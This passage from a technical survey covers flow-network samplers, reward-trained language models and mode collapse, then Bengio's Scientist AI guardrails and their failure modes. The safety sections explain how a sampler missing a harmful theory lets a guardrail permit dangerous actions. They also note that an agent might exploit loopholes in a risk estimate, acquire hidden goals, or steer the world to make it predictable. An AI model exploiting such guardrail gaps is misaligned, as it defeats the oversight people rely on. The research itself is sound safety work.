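A second calculation tests whether the search would have found fewer peaks with a quarter as many starting points. If so, the search was probably incomplete, and the user gets a warning. Of 60 trials, 16 passed this test, and 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. The exception shows that the test can fail when both searches miss a peak that is hard to reach. If each starting point has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a particular peak, 256 of them will miss it 77% of the time. Xu also proved that no finite number of evaluations can rule out a missing peak, because a narrow one could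 always lie far from every point tested.

The check worked less well on a cluster of 13 particles, which has about 1,500 stable arrangements. At low temperatures, one arrangement holds nearly all the probability, and the search found it easily. At higher temperatures, several arrangements share the probability, and a search from 500 starting points found only 3% to 4% of the probability found from 6,000.

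## Language models trained to sample explanations

A language model builds a text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Only one path leads to each text, and the model can compute the text's exact probability. These properties suit the losses used for flow networks, which researchers have used to train language models to sample chains of reasoning. The more common way to train a language model on a reward is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which also has an exact target distribution.

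### A chain of reasoning as a hidden cause

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat the reasoning between a question and its answer as something to infer. Write X for the question, Z for the chain of reasoning and Y for the answer. The base model, meaning the language model before this training, supplies both parts of Bayes' rule:

posterior of Z = p(Z | X) × p(Y | X, Z) / (sum of the same product over every chain)

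The prior is the probability that the model writes the chain of reasoning Z after the question, and the likelihood is the probability that it then gives the answer Y. Suppose the model writes a careful chain with probability 0.01 and then gives the right answer with probability 0.9. It writes a careless chain with probability 0.2 and then gives the right answer with probability 0.005. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives weights of 0.009 for the careful chain and 0.001 for the careless one. Although the model writes the careless chain 20 times as often, the careful chain is nine times as probable given the right answer.

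Ordinary left-to-right generation can't sample from this posterior, because the model has to choose the chain before it reaches the answer. Adding up the weights of all chains is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10^23 chains of just five tokens.

Hu, Jain and colleagues start with a copy of the base model and train it with a version of subtrajectory balance, using prior times likelihood as the reward. The sampler can stop after any token, as DAG-GFlowNet can stop at any graph. For each partial chain s and each longer version s′, training tries to satisfy

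R(s) × P_F(tokens from s to s′) × P(stop | s′) = R(s′) × P(stop | s)

If this holds for every pair, the sampler draws chains from the posterior. The loss requires a reward for every partial chain, which *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes as infeasible for chains of thousands of tokens. The two reasoning tasks in the 2023 experiments had limits of 5 and 20 tokens.

### Early results and the role of seeded examples

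Hu, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, for a random integer between 0 and 100, a task with a target distribution simple enough to check directly. The model's answers initially had a KL divergence of 3.37 from the uniform distribution, which flow-network training reduced to about 0.0001. PPO with an equal reward for every valid number taught the model to give valid numbers, but it still gave some far more often than others.

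GPT-2 Large filled in the missing fourth sentence of five-sentence stories, with 900 stories for training and 100 for testing. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the results 3.4 out of 5. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the example texts, scored 2.7, and prompting scored 2.4.

The arithmetic task used GPT-J with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked solutions, and covered sums of three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions.

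| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 20 worked solutions | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Flow network, 50 seeded solutions | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| Flow network, 10 seeded solutions | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| Flow network, no seeded solutions | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

The flow network was trained on samples from itself, samples from a flattened copy of itself, and a replay buffer that initially held the worked solutions. Without those solutions in the buffer, it did worse than PPO. Hu, Jain and colleagues suggest that good chains were then too hard to find.

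Seeds also helped when GPT-J classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. In this task, the base model generated the seeds. With 20 labelled examples, the flow network's accuracy was 81.1% with seeds and 68.7% without, compared with 69.1% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning reached 89.7% and the seeded flow network 87.7%.

High accuracy doesn't show that a sampler matches the posterior. For the question 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the model trained with PPO just repeated the sum, which had a log reward of −2.39, while the flow network wrote a correct chain with a log reward of −11.72. An exact sampler would therefore write the useless repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct chain. Hu, Jain and colleagues attribute the flow network's success to matching the whole distribution, but on this question a closer match would have made its answers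 worse. The seeded solutions probably kept it near good chains whose rewards were too low.

### The target distribution of a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model to maximize its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let p0 be the base model's distribution, p the trained model's distribution, r(y) the reward for a text y, and β the strength of the penalty. The objective is

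J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / p0(y) ]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J = −β Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / ( p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

Now let ζ be the sum of p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, and let π(y) be p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / ζ. Then

J = β log ζ − β × KL(p, π)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals π. The optimum is therefore the base model reweighted by exp(r/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this kind of training as inference, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. If the reward is log p(Y | X, Z) and β is 1, the target is exactly the posterior over reasoning chains described above.

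Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence to the target posterior, so the model can miss modes, as variational inference does. But a model that has reached the optimum can also produce nearly identical answers, if the posterior is concentrated on them.

### An exact optimum that looks collapsed

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The base model gives A with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.001, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones a reward of 0. These are the exact optima:

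| Penalty strength β | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.23% | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.97% | 0.99% | 0.04% |
| 0.01 | 99.01% | 0.99% | almost 0 |

The reward multiplies both correct answers by the same factor, so A stays 100 times as common as B at every β. At a β of 0.1, there is a 92% chance that eight draws from the exact optimum are all A. Someone looking at those draws would probably conclude that the model had collapsed, although further training could not improve it on this objective.

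*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain much of the diversity loss in fine-tuning. It also shows that small reward differences can have large effects. If two answers are equally common in the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one about 10^43 times as probable. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a related result for whole solution strategies. The optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to β.

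GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target. Their method, MARA, picks the high-reward answer most common in the base model and raises the rewards of the other high-reward answers to compensate for their rarity. In the example, with β at 0.1, B's reward rises from 1 to 1.46, which makes A and B equally probable.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal rewards. Under ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model preferred. Many MARA runs output both about equally often. The exact optimum of ordinary training keeps the base model's ratio between 1 and 2, so any run that settled on 2 must have moved away from that ratio. The shape of the target therefore can't explain every collapse.

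MARA also did well on creative questions with Qwen3-1.7B, but the result depends on the measure of diversity:

| Model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO, a standard method | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

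All three trained models used more varied wording than the base model but expressed a narrower range of meanings. A posterior sampler should not aim to give every explanation equal probability. If explanation A has 100 times the prior probability of explanation B, and both explain the evidence equally well, an exact sampler should draw A 100 times as often.

### Collapse caused by training

Many fine-tuning studies measure Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In the example, the exact optimum makes B about ten times as common as it was in the base model. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum never makes a correct answer rarer, so Pass@k can't fall on any training question for any k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes it as common for Pass@1 to rise during training while Pass@k falls at high k. This decline must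 come from the training process or from poor generalization to new questions.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, isolated one cause by removing the KL penalty. Every distribution over correct answers then has the same average reward, so the objective sets no proportions between them. They studied GRPO, which draws a group of K answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. A common correct answer appears more often in the group and so gets more reinforcement. For two correct answers A and B, the expected change in log [ p(A) / p(B) ] in one step is

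learning rate × reinforcement per correct answer × K × [ p(A) − p(B) ]

The gap therefore widens whenever A is ahead. In a small simulation with three correct answers, training collapsed onto one of them even when all three started equally likely, and chance differences in the first groups determined which one. An answer much rarer than 1/K seldom appears in a group. With groups of eight, an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from about 92% of them.

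Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks, the penalty improved Pass@k and kept Pass@1 competitive. The largest gain was 10 percentage points in Pass@64 on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The variety of equations in correct solutions rose by up to 45%.

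Other remedies change which answers or problems affect training most. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare successes count for more. The overtraining study updates the model only on problems where it has not yet found a correct answer. On difficult benchmarks, this raised Pass@256 above the base model's level. Training on problems that the model already solves adds little to what it can do but keeps narrowing the range of its answers.

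GX-Chen and colleagues proved that forward and reverse KL penalties both preserve the base model's ratio between equally rewarded answers at the optimum, but the two can behave differently before training reaches it. In experiments from *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), training with a reverse KL penalty produced one style of solution, while a forward KL penalty produced several and improved Pass@k. A forward KL penalty averages over the base model's answers, so it can keep penalizing the trained model for no longer producing one of them. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also says that the penalty affects both the target and the divergence that training minimizes.

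### Matching rewards instead of maximizing them

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train language models with a form of trajectory balance and describe this as matching the distribution of rewards instead of maximizing the reward. Before two practical changes, their target is the base model multiplied by exp(15r), which is also the target of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with a β of 1/15. A would therefore still be 100 times as common as B.

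They compared methods on six mathematics benchmarks, using Qwen2.5 models. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 16 attempts per problem.

| Model size | Base model | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 23.0 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | 22.7 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 48.4 |

GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems nearly twice as high for FlowRL as for PPO. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a different 7-billion-parameter model solved 56.3% of problems at least once in 16 attempts after training with FlowRL, 54.5% after training with PPO and 49.5% before training.

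These results don't show that FlowRL matched its stated target, because its practical changes alter that target. It divides log-probabilities by the length of the text to prevent exploding gradients. At zero loss, this gives

log [ p(y) / p0(y) ] = length of y × (scaled reward − log Z)

If the bracketed term equals 0.05, training multiplies the probability of a 100-token answer by 148 and of an equally correct 200-token answer by about 22,000. FlowRL also rescales rewards within each group of eight answers, so the target shifts as the model improves. A correct answer's rescaled reward is about 2.6 if it is the only correct one in its group, but about 0.4 if seven are correct.

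*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that FlowRL still minimizes a reverse KL and can lose modes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the training procedure. Removing the weights that correct for slightly outdated training samples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.6% to 26.7%.

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned Z with random noise, and average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. A wrong Z doesn't change the average on-policy gradient of ordinary trajectory balance, which makes this result less surprising. They also found that 55 of FlowRL's 421 training steps had gradient norms above a million. Their own method estimates Z from each group of answers, which kept training stable. They proved that, without length scaling or active clipping, zero loss gives the right distribution, but they say this doesn't guarantee that training will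 reach it.

Trajectory balance can also train a model on answers from its older versions. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) had several processors generate answers continuously while another trained the model from a shared replay buffer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method was nearly 50 times faster than the only other method with comparable accuracy. On summarizing Reddit posts, it matched PPO's win rate of 0.86.

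Sampling older answers too often lowered the win rate on summaries. The win rate was 0.80 when 60% of the sampling favoured the newest answers in the replay buffer and 0.82 at 50%, but it fell to 0.67 at 40%. The mathematics and summary tests measured accuracy, quality and speed but not diversity, so they don't show whether the buffer preserved rare solutions.

### What can be checked without the full posterior

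For any two texts, a user can compare the ratio of the sampler's probabilities with the ratio of their target weights. Both ratios are exact, but the comparison covers only texts that someone has already found.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) estimates the ELBO from the sampler's own draws, which can rank two samplers with the same target. But in the example with β at 0.1, an otherwise exact sampler that never gave answer B would score only 0.01 nats below the optimum.

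Measuring the distance itself requires some exact draws from the target, as in the two-sided check on the Ising model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) develops a similar check for language models. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) obtains the exact draws by simulating the data. The same idea works for reasoning chains, because if the base model generates a chain and then an answer, the chain is an exact draw from the posterior for that answer.

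A user can also draw exact samples from a KL-penalized target if the highest possible reward is known. In the example, the user would sample the base model, keep every correct answer, and keep each wrong one with probability exp(−1/β). Ten thousand samples would yield about 1,010 exact draws, about 10 of them B. But if the base model solved a problem only once in a million attempts, a thousand exact draws would take about a billion samples. The check is therefore least practical on hard problems, where training would be most useful.

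### From texts to scientific hypotheses

A scientific hypothesis can be worded in many ways. In the film review task, the three most common rationales for objective sentences were that the review was "about a factual event" (11.5%), "describing a factual event" (10.2%) and "based on a factual statement" (9.5%). A count of distinct texts would treat these as three explanations. To find the probability of a hypothesis, a user would have to recognize all its wordings and add up their probabilities.

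The language model's likelihood is a more serious problem. It measures how probable an answer is after a given chain of reasoning, not whether the reasoning is true, and in the arithmetic task it favoured meaningless repetition. Hu, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the base model's knowledge. An exact sampler of this kind, applied to a scientific hypothesis, would reproduce the model's errors about what the evidence supports.

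ERRLESS, a 2026 system described by Mila, is closer to a sampler of scientific hypotheses. It builds algebraic formulas that could explain a set of measurements and uses reinforcement learning to sample them from their posterior. It judges how strongly the evidence supports each formula by the formula's fit to the measurements, rather than by asking a language model. The sampler is exact only at convergence. Its competitive results on the Feynman benchmark, a set of physics formulas, don't establish that it gives rival formulas the right probabilities.

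## Safety bounds computed from a Bayesian posterior

A sampler that gives a rival formula too little probability may waste some of a scientist's time, but the same error is more serious in a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when the action's estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Since 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored much of the work on flow networks, has proposed guardrails that get their posterior over theories from an amortized sampler.

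In the three-theory example, A, B and C have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose they give some action harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.8. The posterior estimate of the risk is

0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.081

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 blocks the action. A sampler that has lost C but draws A and B in the correct ratio gives

2/3 × 0.001 + 1/3 × 0.002 = 0.0013

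and the guardrail permits the action. After 1,000 draws from this sampler, the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 0.00130 to 0.00136, so the estimate looks very precise.

### From averaging theories to searching for harmful ones

*Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023) describes a robot facing two doors, with two equally likely theories about them. Under one theory, the left door kills people and the right door leads to cake. Under the other, the left door leads to cake and the right door is neutral. A robot that picks one theory at random and goes for the cake has a 25% chance of killing people, whereas a robot that considers both takes the right-hand door, which is harmless under either theory.

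The proposal needed one network to sample theories from the posterior and another to learn the averaged answer directly, because there would be too many theories to average one by one. Bengio expected more computation to make the system safer, since a flow network with zero loss recovers the posterior. But he acknowledged that training might miss some modes, and offered a weaker guarantee. If training included every theory that people have written down, no human would find a permitted action outrageously dangerous, though the action could still be dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw.

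Averaging risk over the posterior can also fail when the correct theory is among those considered. If the correct theory is the only one that predicts catastrophe and its posterior probability is small, the average risk is small too. Bengio therefore suggested searching the probable theories for one that predicts catastrophe.

He made this search central to his 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. The guardrail rejects an action if it finds any theory for which

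posterior probability × probability of harm > threshold

For theory C the product is 0.08, so the guardrail blocks the action. The essay proposes finding such theories quickly by sampling from the posterior on the assumption that the action causes harm. C would then make up 98.5% of the draws instead of 10%. The aim is a guarantee that converges to an exact upper bound on risk as computation increases.

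Bengio distinguishes three kinds of error in a trained sampler. Slightly wrong probabilities are the easiest to handle, because users can measure the training error and put confidence intervals around the estimates. Spurious modes, which are implausible theories to which the sampler assigns high probability, mostly make the guardrail too cautious. He calls missing modes the "really serious danger", because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm.

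Spurious modes can be dangerous too. Suppose the sampler gives 95% of its probability to a false theory that predicts no harm. C's share falls to 0.005 and its product to 0.004, so the guardrail permits the action. But this error is easier to correct than a missing mode, because the sampler keeps drawing the false theory, which reveals the theory's low weight during training.

### A cautious theory from independent data

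*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory, which the user doesn't know. The bounds use the exact posterior.

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes a list of candidate theories, possibly infinite, in which no two make identical predictions about the data and the true theory has a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory's posterior probability tends to 1, so after some number of observations, N, it is always the most probable theory.

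The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability. From N onwards, the true risk is at most the risk that the cautious theory predicts. To see why, let t be the true theory and c the cautious one:

posterior(t) × harm(c) ≥ posterior(c) × harm(c) ≥ posterior(t) × harm(t)

The first inequality holds because t is the most probable theory, and the second because c has the largest product. Dividing by posterior(t) gives the bound.

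The bound can fail before N. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.05, while a false theory has 0.6 and 0.01. Multiplying each theory's two probabilities gives 0.005 for the true theory and 0.006 for the false one, so the rule selects the false theory and gives a bound of 0.01, a fifth of the true harm probability.

The theorem doesn't give the size of N. On average, each observation raises the log posterior odds of the true theory against a rival by the KL divergence between their predictions. If that divergence is 0.01 nats and the prior favours the rival by 1,000 to 1, it takes about 690 observations for the two theories to become equally probable.

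Bengio and colleagues also show that the posterior may never settle when the true theory is not among the candidates. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two candidate theories give heads a probability of 60% and 40%. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

### Dependent data and the set of plausible theories

An agent's actions affect what it observes later, so its data are not independent. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for this case that holds at every time step, at a confidence level the user chooses.

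The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability. Averaged over the next observation z, its new value is

Σ P(z | truth) × [ Σ posterior(j) × P(z | j) ] / [ posterior(truth) × P(z | truth) ]

where the inner sum runs over all theories j. The factor P(z | truth) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most 1. The inverse therefore never rises on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.2, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior probability ever falls below 0.01.

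The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ this plausible set always contains the true theory. The highest harm probability under any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the true risk.

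In the three-theory example, the priors were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The user doesn't know which theory is true, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05 times the smallest prior, 0.2, which is 0.01. With α at 0.005, the set contains all three theories and the bound is 0.8.

Unlike the first theorem, this one allows theories that make identical predictions. For example, one theory might define harm as damage that has occurred, and another as damage that someone has recorded. As long as the records are correct, no data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the set very probably keeps both theories, so an agent could avoid even a first act of tampering with the records if the correct theory counts tampering as harmful.

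α must be tiny when the hypothesis space is large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory. If the true theory takes 100 bits, its prior is about 8 × 10^−31, and 95% confidence requires an α below 4 × 10^−32. Even an exact sampler would draw a theory with a posterior probability of 4 × 10^−32 only about once in 2.5 × 10^31 draws. Bengio and colleagues say that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone.

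### What the cautious rules add

The table applies each rule to the same action, with a threshold of 0.01. In the middle column, the exact posterior probabilities are 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01.

| Quantity compared with the threshold | C has probability 0.1 | C has probability 0.01 | Sampler has lost C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk over all theories | 0.081, blocked | 0.0093, permitted | 0.0013, permitted |
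| Largest product of posterior and harm | 0.08, blocked | 0.008, permitted | 0.0007, permitted |
| Harm under the cautious theory | 0.8, blocked | 0.8, blocked | 0.002 at most, permitted |
| Highest harm in the plausible set, α = 0.005 | 0.8, blocked | 0.8, blocked | 0.002, permitted |

The rules from the theorems add protection when a dangerous theory is improbable but the sampler has still found it. Averaging blocks this action only if C's probability is at least 1.1%, while the cautious theory's harm probability blocks it once C's probability exceeds about 0.08%. If the sampler misses C, every rule permits the action, because the rules use only theories that the sampler has found.

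The cautious theory can be less strict than the average. Suppose C is 200 slightly different theories, each with a posterior probability of 0.0005 and a harm probability of 0.8. Each product is 0.0004, below the 0.0006 for A and B, so the rule picks A or B and permits the action. The average is still 0.081, which is high enough to block the action.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward, so there are 1,024 candidate theories. The agent learns about the list from its rewards and tends to choose actions with high expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps.

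Each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes. Averaging over the posterior prevented all deaths at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The plausible-set guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging. The cautious-theory guardrail was about as strict as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α, although the game violates the cautious-theory guardrail's assumptions.

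Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent had a high death rate at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks add up over many actions. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk of death each would kill the agent 93% of the time.

Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives 95% confidence in this game only if α is below 0.00005. When α was larger, the bound from the plausible set overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But when α was large, the bound usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time. The high overall rate of overestimates came from less dangerous actions, for which an overestimate matters less.

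The experiment had only 1,024 theories, so the guardrails could compute the posterior exactly. It therefore tests the decision rules but not what happens when an amortized sampler misses a theory.

Bengio and colleagues say that correcting a learned predictor's errors is an open problem, and that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. They also ask how to estimate the posterior efficiently and how to find a cautious theory at decision time, and suggest amortized inference for both. Because a full theory of all the data would be too large to handle, they want bounds that need only partial explanations. It is also unclear how to limit overcaution, or how to turn a safety rule written in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

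### Approximate inference in the Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the guardrail part of a larger system. A world model samples theories and generates synthetic data, and a second network, the inference machine, learns from those data to answer questions. More computation should bring both closer to the exact probabilities without more real data. But a theory that the world model never samples would also be missing from the synthetic data, so training on those data would not correct the inference machine.

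The paper divides the errors left by finite training into two kinds. In the first, the sampler has found a mode but got its details slightly wrong. Confidence intervals can then make the guardrail stricter. For example, an estimated risk of 0.008 with an interval from 0.004 to 0.012 would fail a threshold of 0.01 because the interval's upper end exceeds it. In the second, the sampler has missed a mode entirely, which is harder to fix. The paper compares finding every mode to searching for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter, and says that only trying every possible theory could guarantee finding them all. As a partial remedy, it proposes giving the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses.

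Limited computation can also distort the weight of a theory that the sampler has found. The system may have to estimate a theory's likelihood with the inference machine, which tends to underestimate it when the theory's predictions take a lot of computation to work out. The paper gives the example of quantum physics, whose equations take too much computation to apply to large molecules, so the system would give more weight to approximate theories from chemistry.

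A guardrail could therefore give too little weight to a harmful outcome with a complicated cause. If the inference machine underestimated C's likelihood by a factor of 20, the average risk would fall from 0.081 to 0.006, and the guardrail would permit the action.

The paper acknowledges that researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models.

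### Whether more computation finds the missing theory

Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, replies that the estimates can converge to the true posterior with "asymptotic compute", without needing unlimited data. This is correct if training covers every theory, but it leaves open how much computation is needed to cover a particular missing theory.

Suppose an on-policy sampler reaches C once in 10^30 draws. Increasing the training run from 10^12 paths to 10^15 raises the chance of reaching C from 10^−18 to 10^−15. The estimated risk settles at 0.0013, but it would rise about sixtyfold if training found C and learned its correct weight. A user therefore can't tell from a settled estimate whether it is correct. The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to limited computation.

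Aiming the search at harmful theories helps if, for example, the sampler draws C once in a million samples. Assuming that harm occurs raises this to about once in 1,700, and a user who finds C can compute its weight and correct the estimate. But the assumption can multiply a theory's probability by at most 750 here, the reciprocal of the estimated risk, so it makes little difference to a theory the sampler draws once in 10^30 samples. Bengio notes that the same network would supply both distributions, so a mode missing from the posterior would be missing from the harm-conditioned version too.

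A separate sampler could train directly on the product of reward and harm probability. This product is 0.006 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.8 for C, so C would have almost all of the target's probability. But a sampler that had found only A and B could still reach zero on-policy loss, with Z at 0.012. The new target gives C more weight once training finds it, but does not make C easier to find.

In the 2023 talk, Bengio argued that a network could guess where unseen modes are. For example, after finding peaks at three corners of a rectangle, it might look for one at the fourth. But a theory that predicts a rare catastrophe may not resemble those that predict safety, and then this kind of guessing would not find it.

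A more direct remedy is to add human theories to the training data. If someone has already written down C, this exposes the sampler's error at once. Bengio points out that human theories would have a relatively high prior, because the system can describe a theory by citing the paper it appears in. An index to ten million papers needs only 24 bits. This remedy does not cover dangers no one has thought of, which may be more common when the guardrail judges actions by a system more capable than people.

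The essay's most ambitious idea, which Bengio credits to his collaborator David Dalrymple, is to prove mathematically that no theory exceeds the threshold. In the small example, such a proof is possible without knowing C. The products of prior and likelihood for A and B add up to 0.009, so a missing theory can exceed the threshold of 0.01 only if its own product is above 0.00009. Its likelihood is at most 1, so its prior must also be above 0.00009. The priors of all theories other than A and B add up to 0.5, so at most 5,555 of them can have a prior that high, and a computer could check them all.

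This argument no longer works with more data. A theory that gives each of 1,000 observations a probability of 0.9 has a likelihood of about 2 × 10^−46, so an upper limit of 1 on every other theory's likelihood rules out almost nothing. A useful proof would need much tighter limits on the likelihoods of whole groups of theories, including theories the sampler has never drawn.

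## The 2026 safety argument for a predictor that has not converged

The bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* use the exact posterior, which a trained network only approximates. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a safety argument for networks that have not reached the posterior. They bound the probability that training produces a network whose errors would let a harmful plan through, and the bound holds at every step of training.

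Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues worry most about a network that acquires a hidden goal. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical companion essay, they point out that a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, and neither does the training target, an idealized scientist. The difficulty is keeping the network from acquiring goals during training.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

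The Predictor, Q, is a network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. The statements can be in ordinary language, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", or in mathematics or code.

Much of the training text contains claims that may be false. A processing step called contextualization therefore records most of the text as communication acts, such as "the Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is flat". It reserves a separate factual form for measurements, proofs, program outputs and hypotheses about the world. Users ask questions in the factual form, so the answers should describe the world rather than what a person would say about it.

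The Explainer is an amortized sampler that proposes hidden statements that might explain the data or help to answer a question. The Predictor estimates whether each proposed statement is true, and the system averages over the possibilities. For one proposed statement s, the rule is

P(y | x) = P(s | x) × P(y | x, s) + P(not s | x) × P(y | x, not s)

This rule holds for any s, so the Explainer can omit an explanation without making the answer wrong. In the three-theory example, suppose it proposes only theory A. An exact Predictor assigns A a probability of 0.6 and estimates the risk of harm as 0.001 if A is true and about 0.2 if A is false, because C might then be true. The weighted average is still the correct 0.081.

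The answer is wrong when the Predictor also neglects C. It then gives A a probability of 2/3 and estimates the risk as 0.002 if A is false, so the average falls to 0.0013. The two gaps can easily occur together, because the Explainer's proposals determine which hidden statements the Predictor is trained on.

Bengio and colleagues require only a loss, J, that is zero when Q equals the posterior on every query and positive otherwise; they do not give a training algorithm. Either forward KL or reverse KL, averaged over all queries, would qualify, although the two penalize a missing explanation very differently. On-policy trajectory balance would not qualify, because a sampler that never draws C can reach zero loss.

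### Training without feedback from consequences

The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. For example, developers could not release several versions and keep the one that led to the best outcomes. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Bengio warned that a system rewarded for its future accuracy could gain by making the world easier to predict, for example by killing everyone.

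The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, a trusted election forecast might change how people vote. Training therefore asks hypothetically what would follow if the system released the probability q. No result of an actual release enters the same training run. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

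Formally, consequence invariance is a symmetry condition under which swapping two futures that are equally probable under the prior should make no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast can shift the chance of an upward move between 25% and 75%. A consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes the number up at −3 must push it down equally hard at 3, so it cannot steer the number towards 5, which would require pushing up at both. It can still steer the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that goal unchanged.

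Consequence invariance applies to the training process and not to each network, because a half-trained network will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors. The requirement removes one reason for training to favour harmful networks, but a network can still neglect an explanation because the explanation is hard to find.

### Which predictors count as dangerous

The designers first choose a harmful event. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail gets two probabilities of that event from the Predictor, one if the system releases the answer and one if it withholds it. The guardrail converts both to log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least α.

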